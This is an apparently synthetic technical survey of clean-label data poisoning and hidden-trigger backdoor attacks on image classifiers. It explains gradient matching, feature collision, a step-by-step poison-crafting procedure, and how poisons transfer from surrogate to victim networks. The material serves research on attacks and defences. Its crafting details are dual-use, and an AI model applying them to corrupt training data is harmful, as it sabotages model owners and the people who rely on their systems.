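# Data poisons crafted on surrogate networks: ensembles, staggered checkpoints, retraining and the gap to unseen victims

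## Poisoned training data and the victim the attacker cannot see

In a data poisoning attack, someone alters part of a model's training data so that the trained model makes mistakes the attacker wants. The attacker never touches the model itself. Developers often gather training images from the web or from users, which lets outsiders contribute. In a clean-label attack, the contributed images look ordinary and have correct labels, so a person checking them would probably let them through.

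Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training. Suppose that an attacker wants a network to label one particular photograph of a dog, which is not in the training set, as "frog". The attacker takes 500 of the training images of frogs, 1% of the training set, and shifts each pixel value by at most 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The images still show frogs and carry the label "frog". Somebody else then trains a new network on all 50,000 images. Its accuracy on other photographs hardly changes, but if the attack has worked, it labels the dog a frog. The 500 altered images are the poisons, the 1% is the poison budget, the 16 is the perturbation bound (ε), and the new network is the victim. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) used this pairing of dog and frog as one of its ten CIFAR-10 test cases.

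Such a targeted poison aims at one or a few images that the attacker picks in advance and does not need to alter later. A backdoor works on any image of a chosen class, but the attacker must add a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, to each image at test time. Older backdoor attacks stamp the patch onto training images and often change their labels, which an inspector can see. In a hidden-trigger backdoor, the patch appears nowhere in the training data. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) altered 500 CIFAR-10 images within the same bound of 16. Networks trained with these images gave the attacker's label to most patched images of the chosen class. Their average accuracy on clean images was 92.16%, against 92.31% without poisons.

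Other poisons make the model less accurate overall. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) almost doubled the error of a simple classifier of handwritten digits with poisoned points that made up less than 6% of the training data, though they also gave those points wrong labels. Deep networks are harder to degrade in this way. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), the clean-label attacks that manage it assume the attacker controls almost the entire training set.

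### An optimisation with a training run inside it

The attacker wants the alterations that, once somebody has trained a network on them, give the lowest loss on the attacker's chosen answer. This is a bilevel problem, one optimisation nested in another. Geiping and colleagues write it, for a single target, as

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^{t};\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\Delta)\ \text{minimises the average of}\ \mathcal{L}\bigl(F(x_i+\Delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\bigr)\ \text{over}\ i=1,\dots,N$$

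Here F is the network and θ its weights, xᵗ is the target (the dog), and y^adv is the label the attacker wants ("frog"). The N training images xᵢ have correct labels yᵢ, and Δᵢ is the change to image i. No pixel may change by more than ε, and Δᵢ is zero for every image outside the budget. The loss 𝓛 is small when the network gives the stated label with confidence. The right-hand side is ordinary training, which the victim's owner runs without considering the dog. For a backdoor, the left-hand side becomes an average over images of the chosen class with the patch added.

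To improve a poison step by step, the attacker needs to know how the loss on the dog would change if one pixel of one frog were slightly brighter. That pixel affects the dog only through the trained weights, which result from a long series of small updates. Muñoz-González and colleagues described two ways to compute this derivative, as of 2017. One is a formula that applies if training has reached an exact minimum, but it contains the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column for every weight. For a network with a million weights, that matrix would have a trillion entries. Shortcuts avoid building the matrix, but they still require an exact minimum, and reaching one takes too much computation for a deep network.

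The alternative is to work backwards through every update, which ordinarily means storing every intermediate version of the weights. The 2017 method instead recomputed them by running the training in reverse, and it cut training short, at 60 to 200 iterations in experiments on small models. A full run is much longer. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, trained their CIFAR-10 victims for 200 passes in batches of 125 images, or 80,000 updates, but looked only two updates ahead when crafting poisons. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues still listed the computational demands of the bilevel problem as an open challenge.

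Even an exact solution would hold for only one training run, and the attacker cannot choose which run the victim's owner performs. Huang and colleagues argue that solving the problem perfectly for one random start would fit the poisons too closely to it.

### What the attacker does not know

An attacker who can only contribute images may be ignorant of any of the following:

- The initial weights. Training from scratch starts from random numbers, and different starts end in different networks.
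- The order of the data. Training software usually reshuffles the images before each pass, so the attacker cannot tell which poisons will fall into the same batch, or when.
- Augmentation. Most owners have their software crop and flip images at random during training, so the network seldom receives a poison exactly as the attacker made it.
- The learning rate and the length of training, along with related settings such as the batch size and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates).
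- The architecture, meaning the number, type and arrangement of the layers.
- The rest of the data. In the example the attacker controls 500 images and may have to guess at the other 49,500.
- Any defence, such as a filter that discards unusual images before training, or noise that the owner adds to the updates.

Experiments often grant the attacker some of these. Souri and colleagues, for instance, prepare their poisons with networks trained on the same dataset the victim will use, and Huang and colleagues give the victim the same training settings as the attacker in most of their tests. Targeted attacks also assume that the attacker has the exact target image, and their success can depend heavily on that assumption. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a benchmark study of several attacks, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced one that succeeded 92% of the time, but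 its success rate fell to 7% when they flipped the target image from left to right.

Since the attacker cannot know which network will result, a sensible aim is to do well on average over all the networks that might:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F_v(x^{t};\theta_v(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\Big]$$

Each v is one complete way the training could go. Huang and colleagues average over initial weights and training paths. The same expression covers the other unknowns if v also ranges over settings, architectures, datasets and defences.

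A surrogate is a network that the attacker trains or downloads to compute the poisons. In this formula, it is one sample of v. The attacker fits the poisons to it, now often by gradient matching, which alters them so that training on them moves the weights in the direction that serves the attacker's goal. This can fail in two ways. One network may be too small a sample, so that the poisons exploit quirks that a network trained from another random start does not share. The attacker may also be sampling from the wrong population, for example by training only one family of architectures when the victim belongs to another, and then more samples of the same kind may not help. Strictly speaking, a surrogate trained only on clean data is not quite a sample of v, because the victim will have learned from the poisons.

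The idea is older than deep networks. Cinà et al. trace it to Nelson et al. and Biggio et al., who proposed that an attacker without the training data could draw a substitute dataset from the same source. Later work also used a substitute for the victim's learning algorithm, and found that poisons transfer better when the surrogate and victim have similar complexity. Two groups then independently began crafting poisons against several networks at once.

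Researchers label attacks by how much the attacker knows about the victim. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the victim's weights. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture but not the initial weights or the random order of the training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the training settings. Usage varies, so the label matters less than which unknowns the experimenters varied. Cinà and colleagues, for example, have no grey-box category and count attacks through surrogates as black-box, so a result that one paper calls grey-box may be called black-box in another.

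### Why feature collision depends on a frozen network

White-box poisoning is realistic mainly when the victim's owner starts from a public network. In fine-tuning, the owner downloads a trained network and adapts it to a new task. Often the owner trains only the last layer and freezes the earlier ones, which serve as a fixed feature extractor that turns each image into a list of numbers. An attacker can download the same extractor. When the owner trains from scratch, every layer starts from random weights, so there is no shared extractor.

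Feature collision is an attack built for the frozen case. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, compute each poison p as

$$p=\arg\min_{x}\ \|f(x)-f(t)\|^{2}+\beta\,\|x-b\|^{2}$$

where f(x) is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, t is the target, and b is an ordinary image from the class whose label the attacker wants. The first term pulls the poison's features onto those of the target. The second keeps the poison looking like b, and β sets the balance between them. When the last layer learns to put the poison in b's class, its decision boundary has to move, and the target, which sits almost on top of the poison, ends up on the wrong side too.

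The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials against a frozen extractor used to tell dogs from fish. Each trial had a different target and used a single poison, which rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average. Shafahi and colleagues caution that the task was unusually favourable to the attack. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit any poison exactly.

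The attack weakened when the researchers trained all the layers. They took a smaller network already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it further on a poisoned frog image whose features matched those of an airplane image. The decision boundary barely moved. The match had relied on flaws in the early layers, and training on the poison with its "frog" label corrected them. The poison's features moved back among those of the other frogs, while the airplane's stayed where they were. Using fifty poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target image, raised the success rate to about 60% for one pair of classes, but the victim had still started from the weights that the attacker used.

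Training from scratch removes that advantage as well. Huang and colleagues tried feature collision on victims trained this way and recorded no successes at any budget. Geiping and colleagues put the feature-collision objective into their own procedure and fooled 1.25% of victims using ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network. Gradient matching fooled 90%, so the procedure did not cause the failure. The feature-collision objective did succeed 52.5% of the time against a six-layer network with the bound loosened to 32. Schwarzschild and colleagues found success rates of 22% with a frozen extractor known to the attacker and 1.33% with training from scratch, both with 1% of the data poisoned and a bound of 8. The two training sets also differed in size (2,500 images against 50,000), so the drop does not isolate the effect of retraining the early layers.

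### How researchers count success

A targeted attack either succeeds or fails on each victim, and it succeeds only if the victim gives the target the attacker's chosen label. If the attacker wanted a dog classified as a frog, classifying it as a cat counts as a failure. Geiping and colleagues draw ten cases at random, each with its own target and classes, make one set of poisons per case, and train eight new CIFAR-10 victims on each set. Their success rate is the average over the ten cases. Huang and colleagues use ten targets and six victims for each.

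Some of the variation comes from the victim's training. Huang and colleagues made 500 poisoned dog images aimed at one photograph of a bird and trained 300 victims on them, changing only the random seed. About half of the victims labelled the bird a dog. The researchers then made five more sets of poisons from new seeds, and the spread of results was nearly identical each time, so randomness in making the poisons explains little of the variation. The attacker here controls the probability of success, and training a single victim gives a poor estimate of it.

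The choice of target matters at least as much. Huang and colleagues attacked 20 airplane photographs in the same way and found that success rates differed widely. They concluded that the particular image matters more than the pair of classes. Unusual images are easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues succeeded with 70% of the 50 airplanes that their network had classified correctly but with the least confidence, compared with 53% of airplanes chosen at random. An attacker or author can therefore raise the success rate considerably by choosing easy targets.

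Attacks on victims that share a target tend to succeed or fail together, so 80 victims spread over ten targets are not 80 independent observations. Geiping and colleagues compute their standard errors over the ten cases, and in one experiment the standard error exceeds 12 percentage points. Schwarzschild and colleagues run 100 trials with randomly drawn targets and classes, which gives a standard error of about 4 points on a success rate of 22%. They found that earlier papers often tested a single pair of classes, in 30 to 50 trials, and that results changed dramatically when they drew the pairs at random.

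Backdoor success is counted per triggered image, so a single victim yields a percentage. In the main CIFAR-10 test by Souri and colleagues, 85.27% of patched images received the attacker's label and 12.96% were still classified correctly. The remaining 2% or so went to other classes and did not count as successes. This figure is not comparable to a targeted success rate of 85%, which is a share of victims rather than images. Backdoor results also vary, from nearly every patched image to few of them, partly because the objects in some classes are large enough to dominate the picture even with the patch in place.

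Averaging results over several victims can also obscure what the attacker knew about each one. In the CIFAR-10 from-scratch test of Schwarzschild and colleagues, the attacker has a ResNet-18, and the reported rate is the mean over three victims, one of which is also a ResNet-18 and two of which have different architectures.

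## How a poison made on one network can work on another

A clean-label attacker cannot put the dog photograph itself into the training set with the label "frog". If they could, the victim would learn it whatever its architecture or starting weights, because deep networks can fit almost any training example. Geiping and colleagues instead use the fact that an image acts on the weights through its gradient, a list with one number per weight, each giving how fast the loss on that image changes as the weight changes. They alter the frog images so that their gradients approximate the gradient of the mislabelled dog. When the victim's owner then trains as usual, each step that lowers the loss on the frogs also tends to lower the loss on the dog labelled "frog".

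### Matching the direction of the gradient

The attacker takes one network already trained on clean data, holds its weights θ fixed, and looks for the alterations Δ that minimise

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

with

$$g_t=\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^{t};\theta),y^{\text{adv}}\big),\qquad g_p=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i;\theta),y_i\big)$$

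The network F, the loss 𝓛, the target xᵗ, the attacker's label y^adv and the training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ are those of the bilevel problem above. P is the number of poisons, 500 in the example, and ∇_θ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights. g_t is the gradient the dog would produce if it were labelled "frog", and g_p is the sum of the poisons' gradients. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results, and the double bars denote a gradient's Euclidean length. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed, so 𝓑 runs from 0 (best for the attacker) to 2.

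The formula ignores the lengths of the gradients because they change dramatically during training, and no fixed set of poisons could match them throughout. In a test on ResNet-18 with a budget of 1% and a bound of 16, matching by direction fooled 91.25% of victims, compared with 61.25% for matching by squared distance, which takes length into account. Squared distance did better only on very thin versions of the network, with a base width below 16 channels instead of the usual 64.

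The objective covers the weights of every layer, so unlike feature collision, it does not depend on a frozen extractor. Geiping and colleagues examined a successfully poisoned network and found that the poisons' features had not moved onto those of the target. Without the bound ε, minimising the objective with only one poison would reconstruct the target image. Some of the same researchers had used a similar objective to recover private training images from their gradients.

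### An example with two weights

Consider a toy network with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and two weights, w and v. The first layer computes h = x₁ + w·x₂ and the second computes the score s = v·h. A positive score means "frog" and a negative score means "dog". For an image labelled "frog", the usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), and a training step moves the weights (w, v) in the direction

$$(v\,x_2,\;\; x_1+w\,x_2)$$

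This is the gradient with its sign reversed and a positive factor left out. Neither change affects the cosine between two images labelled "frog".

Suppose the surrogate has w = v = 1. The dog is the image (−3, 2), with a score of −1. Training on it with the label "frog" would push the weights in the direction (2, −1). An ordinary frog, (2, 1), has a score of 3 and pushes them in the direction (1, 3). The inner product of the two directions is 2·1 + (−1)·3 = −1, and dividing by their lengths, √5 and √10, gives a cosine of −0.14. Training on this frog therefore slightly strengthens the network's classification of the dog as a dog.

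Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most 1. The best choice is to lower x₁ from 2 to 1 and raise x₂ from 1 to 2. The frog's score is still 3, but the frog now pushes the weights in the direction (2, 3). The inner product with the dog's direction becomes 4 − 3 = 1 and the cosine 1/(√5·√13) = 0.12, so the angle shrinks from 98 degrees to 83. With a learning rate of 1, a single step on the altered frog raises the dog's score from −1 to −0.93, whereas a step on the original frog lowers it to −1.03.

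The victim will have other weights. Keeping w at 1 and varying v gives:

| Weight v | Direction for the mislabelled dog | Cosine with the original frog | Cosine with the altered frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, −1) | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| 1 (surrogate) | (2, −1) | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| 2 | (4, −1) | 0.34 | 0.63 |

The attacker computed the alteration only for v = 1, but the improvement in the cosine transfers to every other row. At v = 0.5, however, the improvement is too small to make the cosine positive, so a victim that trains on the poison moves away from the attacker's goal.

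### The procedure

For a real network, Geiping and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train a network on clean data, or download one, and fix its weights.
2. Choose P training images at random from the class whose label the attacker wants.
3. Give each image a random starting alteration within the bound.
4. Shift and crop each altered image at random, flip some of them, and compute 𝓑.
5. Compute how 𝓑 would change with each pixel, and take a step of signed Adam. Adam is a common optimiser, and the signed version keeps only the direction of each pixel's change, so that all pixels move by the same amount. The steps get smaller as the procedure goes on.
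6. Cut back any change that exceeds ε. This is the projection into the bound.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until there have been 250 updates.
8. Start again from step 3 with new random alterations, eight times in all, and keep the set of poisons with the lowest 𝓑.

Step 5 computes how a gradient with respect to the weights changes when a pixel changes. Standard software can do this with one further differentiation, which involves the poisons and the target but none of the clean images. MetaPoison's two-update look-ahead, by contrast, involves clean and poisoned images together. Gradient matching also keeps the surrogate's weights fixed from one step to the next.

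When Geiping and colleagues stopped after 50 steps instead of 250, the success rate fell from 91.25% to 40%. The restarts in step 8 guard against a bad starting point, and adding more of them raised the success rate even with a single surrogate. The attacker chooses among the eight results by their alignment on the surrogate. This saves the computation of training trial victims, but the choice is based only on the one network the attacker can see.

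A fixed budget of poisons works less well when the poisons have to imitate the gradients of several targets at once. With a 1% budget, Geiping and colleagues fooled 90% of victims when there was one target. The success rate per target fell to 65% with two targets and 36.25% with four. The targets were unrelated images, so each needed its own gradient and got a smaller share of the poisons. Raising the budget to 4% brought the rate for four targets back up to 65%. For a single target, a larger budget made little difference. The rate was 95% with a 4% budget and 90% with a 6% budget.

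### What the proof assumes

Why should alignment on a surrogate have any effect on a victim? Geiping and colleagues offer a proof, adapted from a classical result in optimisation, that ordinary training lowers the attacker's loss under certain conditions. Write a for the gradient of the attacker's loss at the victim's current weights, g for the gradient of the whole training loss, γ for the angle between them and α for the learning rate. After one training step,

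$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta-\alpha g)\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)-\alpha\,\|a\|\,\|g\|\cos\gamma+\alpha^{2}C\,\|g\|^{2}$$

The middle term is the gain from moving partly in the direction that the attacker wants. The last term allows for the curvature of the loss, which can spoil that gain if the step is too long. The attacker's loss is sure to fall if the gain is larger, that is, if

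$$\alpha C<\cos\gamma\cdot\frac{\|a\|}{\|g\|}$$

The proposition printed in the paper swaps the two lengths in this ratio. The order shown here matches the proof in the paper's appendix and follows from the inequality.

The argument assumes that the attacker's loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most a constant C times the distance the weights move. Nobody knows C for a deep network, and networks with the common ReLU activation have kinks where the gradient jumps, so the assumption holds only approximately. When Geiping and colleagues plotted the condition for a real training run, they assumed that αC, the step size times C, was about 1, because ordinary gradient descent is guaranteed to converge only when αC is below 1.

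The step-size condition depends on the learning rate, which the victim's owner chooses. It gets harder to meet as the attacker's loss approaches a minimum, because a becomes short. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent on the full training set, whereas real owners use small random batches and momentum, which carries part of each update into the next.

The last premise is alignment, which requires cos γ to stay above some fixed positive number at every step from some point in training onwards. By the proposition, the gradient of the attacker's loss then shrinks to zero. Strictly, the learning rate must also not shrink too quickly, or training could stall before this happens. Even with a zero gradient, the network may still label the dog correctly rather than as a frog, because a zero gradient means only that the attacker's loss has levelled off.

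Crafting does not guarantee that this premise holds, because the attacker optimises the alignment at one set of weights, those of a surrogate that has finished training on clean data. The CIFAR-10 victims in these experiments start from random weights and train for 40 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 128. That is more than 15,000 updates, each at a different set of weights. The toy network shows how the cosine can change sign from one set of weights to another.

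The second gap is that the angle γ in the proof involves the gradient of the whole training set, but the attacker's objective 𝓑 includes only the poisons. In the example, 49,500 unaltered images also affect the weights. If they pushed the weights harder in the opposite direction, the attack would fail even if the poisons' gradient matched the dog's perfectly.

Geiping and colleagues tested whether the alignment lasts by training one ResNet-18 on poisoned data and another on clean data. In every epoch, they measured the average cosine between the attacker's gradient and the gradient of each batch. The cosine was positive for both networks in the first phase of training. Later it stayed positive for the poisoned network but was negative for the clean one, which means ordinary training was pushing the target away from the attacker's label. The gradient for the target's correct label showed the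 reverse pattern.

These averages include many batches with little or no poison. At a budget of 1%, a batch of 128 images contains 1.28 poisons on average, and about 28% of batches contain none. Geiping and colleagues therefore put more weight on the sign of the cosine than on its size. The measurement supports their explanation, but it compares one poisoned network with one clean network. A harder test would be to train several victims on the same poisons and check whether the alignment lasted in those that were fooled but not in the others.

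### Simulating the victim's augmentation

The victim's random cropping and flipping can undo a poison whose effect depends on exact pixel positions. The CIFAR-10 victims in these experiments add a four-pixel border to each side of the image, cut out a random square of the original size, and flip it half the time. That gives 81 positions and two orientations, or 162 versions of every image. Of 500 poisons, only about three per epoch reach the network unchanged.

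Step 4 of the procedure addresses this. At every update, the attacker applies a new random shift, crop and sometimes a flip to each poison, then computes how the original pixels should change to give the transformed image the right gradient. This calculation is possible because the resampling is differentiable, since each pixel of the transformed image is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original. Over 250 updates, the alterations have to work across many versions of the image.

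Geiping and colleagues tested how much this contributes, again on ResNet-18 with a 1% budget and a bound of 16:

| Surrogates | Simulated augmentation in crafting | Victim augments | Success rate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 100% (0) |
| 1 | no | yes | 32.5% (12.27) |
| 1 | yes | yes | 91.25% (6.14) |
| 8 | no | unclear | 78.75% (11.77) |

With one surrogate and no simulated augmentation, the attack fooled every victim that trained without augmentation. These victims all started from new random weights, so changing the starting weights did not hurt the attack in this setting. Ordinary cropping and flipping, however, reduced the attack's success by two thirds. Simulating them raised success by almost 59 points, which recovered most of the loss. This gain is more than four times its standard error, so ten test cases are enough to establish it.

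The original table marks the victims in the eight-surrogate test as not augmenting, but this is probably a mistake. One surrogate already reached 100% against such victims, and the caption presents simulated augmentation as a way to get the robustness of an eight-model ensemble with less computation, which makes sense only if both faced victims that augment. If so, simulating augmentation scored 12.5 points higher than adding seven surrogates, but this difference is smaller than its standard error and does not show that simulation is better.

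When the victim augments its data and the attack does not allow for this, as in the second row, a success rate of around 30% may reflect the weakness of the attack more than the strength of any defence being tested. Model owners can also augment more aggressively than these victims did. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) reports that mixup, which blends pairs of images, and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, significantly weaken poisons, and that the defence also works against adaptive attacks.

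### What makes two networks similar enough

Cropping and flipping are easy to imitate because the attacker can guess roughly what the owner will do, but differences between the networks are harder to anticipate. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) worked out what determines how much weaker an attack becomes when it passes from one model to another. They studied poisons that lower a model's overall accuracy and evasion attacks, which alter the image at test time instead of the training data.

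Let g now be the gradient of the attacker's objective on the victim with respect to the pixels of one poison, including the effect that those pixels have through training. Let ĝ be the same gradient on the surrogate. If the attacker may make a small change of total length ε, the best change according to the surrogate points along ĝ. To a first approximation, it improves the attacker's objective on the victim by

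$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos(\hat g,g)$$

An attacker with full knowledge of the victim would achieve an effect of ε‖g‖. The length of g measures how sensitive the victim is and doesn't depend on the surrogate. The cosine is the fraction of that effect that remains after transfer, so a cosine of 0.5 means half is lost. The same reasoning applies when each pixel has its own bound, as in the image attacks above, except that only the signs of the entries in ĝ matter.

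This alignment differs from the one in gradient matching, where the attacker compares the gradients of different images on a single network, with respect to the weights. Here, the comparison is between two networks' gradients for the same image, with respect to its pixels. The two are connected because, if small pixel changes affect 𝓑 in much the same way on the surrogate and the victim, changes that improve the match on one should improve it on the other, as they did in all three rows of the toy example. Geiping and colleagues cite the earlier result in support of their method, but that result concerned a different objective.

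Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss, which is the variance of the loss at a given point when the surrogate trains on different samples from the same source. If this variance is high, the attack may settle on a solution that exists only for one training sample. Complex models, which can fit their training data more closely, tend to have more variable losses. As victims, they also tend to have larger gradients, which makes them easier to attack than simpler models of the same type.

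For evasion attacks, these factors favour simple surrogates. Demontis and colleagues found a different pattern for poisoning when they trained models to tell handwritten eights from nines, using 500 clean images and up to 125 poisons, on ten random splits of the data. The best surrogates were generally those whose complexity matched the victim's, because their gradients were better aligned with the victim's. Low variability mattered less than alignment, and among support vector machine surrogates, poisons from the more variable ones transferred better. Some poisons did more damage when computed on a surrogate than on the victim itself, which can happen if a smoother surrogate leads the search to a better solution.

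A second experiment, on photographs of faces, confirmed the main pattern, but the average transfer rates of simple and complex surrogates did not differ significantly. Demontis and colleagues suspect that the training sets of 300 images each were too small.

The surrogates in the poisoning experiments were all simple classifiers, such as support vector machines and logistic regression. Neural networks served only as victims, because there was not yet an efficient way to craft accuracy-degrading poisons on them. They resisted poisons made on the simplest linear surrogates quite well. Applying the findings to targeted poisons and deep networks is therefore an extrapolation. The first-order formula is also least reliable when small changes in a poison cause large changes in the trained weights.

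Demontis and colleagues advise attackers to find out how strongly the victim's owner regularises the model (limits how closely it can fit the data) and to train the surrogate in the same way. This advice is still plausible for deep networks. Researchers testing a defence train both networks, so they can measure the alignment between them, which an attacker cannot do before the victim exists. If an attack fails and the cosine is low, the surrogate may have been poor.

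## How large the transfer gap is

The transfer gap is the success rate on victims that match the surrogate minus the success rate on victims that differ from it in a stated respect. Write p(A→B) for the success rate when the attacker makes the poisons on a network of type A and the victim is of type B. The gap is then

$$p(A\to A)-p(A\to B)$$

A large gap can arise because the poisons exploit something in A that B lacks. It can also arise because networks of type B are hard to poison, even for an attacker who has one to practise on. A third success rate, p(B→B), separates these two causes:

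$$p(A\to A)-p(A\to B)=\underbrace{\big[p(A\to A)-p(B\to B)\big]}_{\text{B is harder to poison}}+\underbrace{\big[p(B\to B)-p(A\to B)\big]}_{\text{the surrogate is of the wrong type}}$$

Better surrogates can close only the part of the gap that comes from making the poisons on the wrong type of network. A test also understates the threat to B by this amount if the tester makes the poisons on A.

A "type" can include anything the attacker doesn't know about the victim: the random seed, the architecture, the training settings or the data. Ideally an experiment changes one of these at a time, but many change several. The drops in success rate from changing each one separately need not add up to the drop from changing them all at once, because a success rate cannot fall below zero. A small gap can also reflect a weak attack, since one that succeeds 5% of the time on matching victims can lose at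 most 5 percentage points. All the victims below are undefended, and unless stated otherwise the poisons were crafted on a single architecture.

### A new random seed

Even a victim that otherwise matches the surrogate trains from a new random seed. To measure how much this reduces the poison's success, a researcher would need some victims that repeat the surrogate's starting weights and data order exactly. The usual experiments have only victims with new seeds, so p(A→A) already includes this drop.

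The transfer gap can be close to zero. Geiping and colleagues' attack had a 100% success rate against victims trained without augmentation. With a bound of 8 and victims trained with augmentation, the attack fools 45% of matching victims, but it is unclear from that figure how much of the shortfall is due to the seed.

The loss that the attacker monitors during crafting is a poor substitute for testing the poisons on trained victims. Huang and colleagues tracked this loss while altering frog images to attack an airplane image, with a budget of 10%. The loss stopped improving after about 25 steps and never became low enough to change the airplane's label within the two updates that MetaPoison looks ahead. But when they saved the poisons at intervals and trained 20 victims on each version, the poisons' effect kept growing up to 200 steps.

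### A new architecture

Early papers on clean-label attacks reported high success rates, often on victims identical to the surrogate. In 2020, Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced several of these attacks in settings close to the original ones, then changed one condition at a time and ran 100 trials of each test. Three of the attacks, including feature collision, work on the features of an already trained network. The convex polytope attack surrounds the target's features with those of several poisons. An early hidden-trigger backdoor moves the poisons' features onto those of a patched image. All three did badly on a new architecture:

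| Attack | Surrogate | Matching victims | Other victim | Success on other victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | AlexNet variant | 92% | ResNet-18 | 4% |
| Convex polytope | ResNet-18 | 88% | MobileNet-V2 | 16% |
| Hidden trigger | AlexNet variant | 69% | ResNet-18 | 2% |

AlexNet is an older and simpler design than ResNet-18, and MobileNet-V2 is a compact network meant for phones. Another of the tests suggests that much of the drop in success has a cause other than failure to transfer. In that test, ResNet-18 appears to have been both surrogate and victim. Feature collision still succeeded only 4% of the time, so its entire 88-point gap comes from ResNet-18 being harder to poison. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded 18% of the time, so 51 points of its 67-point gap come from ResNet-18 being harder to poison and 16 from using a different network as the surrogate.

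Schwarzschild and colleagues then proposed a benchmark to test later attacks under the same rules. Every attack gets the same randomly drawn targets and the same images to alter, with a bound of 8 on the changes. On CIFAR-10, the attacker receives one trained ResNet-18. The unfamiliar victims are MobileNet-V2 and VGG11, a plain stack of 11 layers without the shortcut connections of a ResNet. The benchmark separately tests victims that freeze a trained feature extractor and victims trained from scratch.

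With frozen extractors, the strongest attack had the largest transfer gap. Bullseye polytope, a later relative of convex polytope, succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's own extractor and 8.5% of the time on the two other architectures. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs with more classes, its success rate fell from 100% to 10.5%. Feature collision had a much smaller gap on CIFAR-10, falling from 22% to 7%, and the two attacks did about equally well on unfamiliar victims.

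When victims were trained from scratch, the older attacks all had average success rates between 0.67% and 2.67% over the three architectures, against 26% for gradient matching. Geiping and colleagues ran the same benchmark with poisons crafted on one ResNet-18 and reported an average of 29.67%. The attack fooled 45% of ResNet-18 victims and 36% of MobileNet-V2 victims, but only 8% of VGG11 victims.

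With 100 trials, each of these rates has a standard error of 3 to 5 points. The 37-point gap to VGG11 is well established, but the 9-point gap to MobileNet-V2 could be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 7 points if the two sets of trials are independent. Most of the gap to VGG11 seems to come from the choice of surrogate rather than from any immunity in VGG11, since a mixture of surrogates that includes VGG11 raises its rate to 35%.

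Hidden-trigger backdoors crafted by gradient matching show a larger loss on MobileNet-V2. In the main CIFAR-10 test by Souri and colleagues, poisons made on a surrogate of the victim's own architecture gave the attacker's label to 72.92% of patched images on MobileNet-V2 and 75.15% on VGG11, compared with 85.27% on ResNet-18. Moving poisons from one architecture to another gave these results:

| Surrogate | Victim | Success rate | Transfer gap (points) | Part due to the wrong surrogate (points) |
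|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | 29.10% | 56.2 | 43.8 |
| ResNet-18 | VGG11 | 31.96% | 53.3 | 43.2 |
| VGG11 | ResNet-18 | 57.47% | 17.7 | 27.8 |

In the first two rows, the attacker loses about 43 points by using a ResNet-18 instead of a surrogate of the victim's type. The other 10 to 12 points are lost because MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 are somewhat harder to backdoor than ResNet-18. In the last row, the loss from using the wrong type of surrogate is larger than the whole gap, because ResNet-18 is easier to backdoor than VGG11 and this offsets some of the loss.

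Souri and colleagues give no standard errors for the transferred poisons, but those for surrogates of the victim's own type are between 5 and 6 points. If the transferred rates are about as noisy, a loss of 43 points is around five standard errors, so the loss is real but its size is uncertain. In another comparison in the paper, the attack scored 86.60% on VGG11, up from 75.15%, and 78.84% on ResNet-18, down from 85.27%. With the higher VGG11 figure, the attacker would lose 55 points by having only a ResNet-18 as a surrogate.

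The networks in these tests differ in initial learning rate as well as architecture. Souri and colleagues train ResNets at 0.1 and the other two networks at 0.01, so some of the 43 points may come from the difference in learning rate.

Transfer also occurs on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Geiping and colleagues made poisons on several architectures, with a budget of 0.1% and a bound of 16, and tested each set on the other architectures. Poisons made on one architecture could fool another, even when the attacker knew nothing about the victim. They tried each combination on only ten victims, one per target, so the standard error could be up to 16 points. The experiment is therefore too small to rank the architectures.

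### Why the direction matters

Transfer between two networks can be much stronger in one direction than the other, so it doesn't depend only on how similar they are. In the backdoor experiments, VGG11 poisons reached 57% on ResNet-18, while ResNet-18 poisons reached 32% on VGG11. Huang and colleagues also found a large asymmetry, but in their case the ResNet poisons transferred better. Poisons from ResNet20, a small 20-layer ResNet, worked well on VGG13, a plain 13-layer network, while poisons from VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20.

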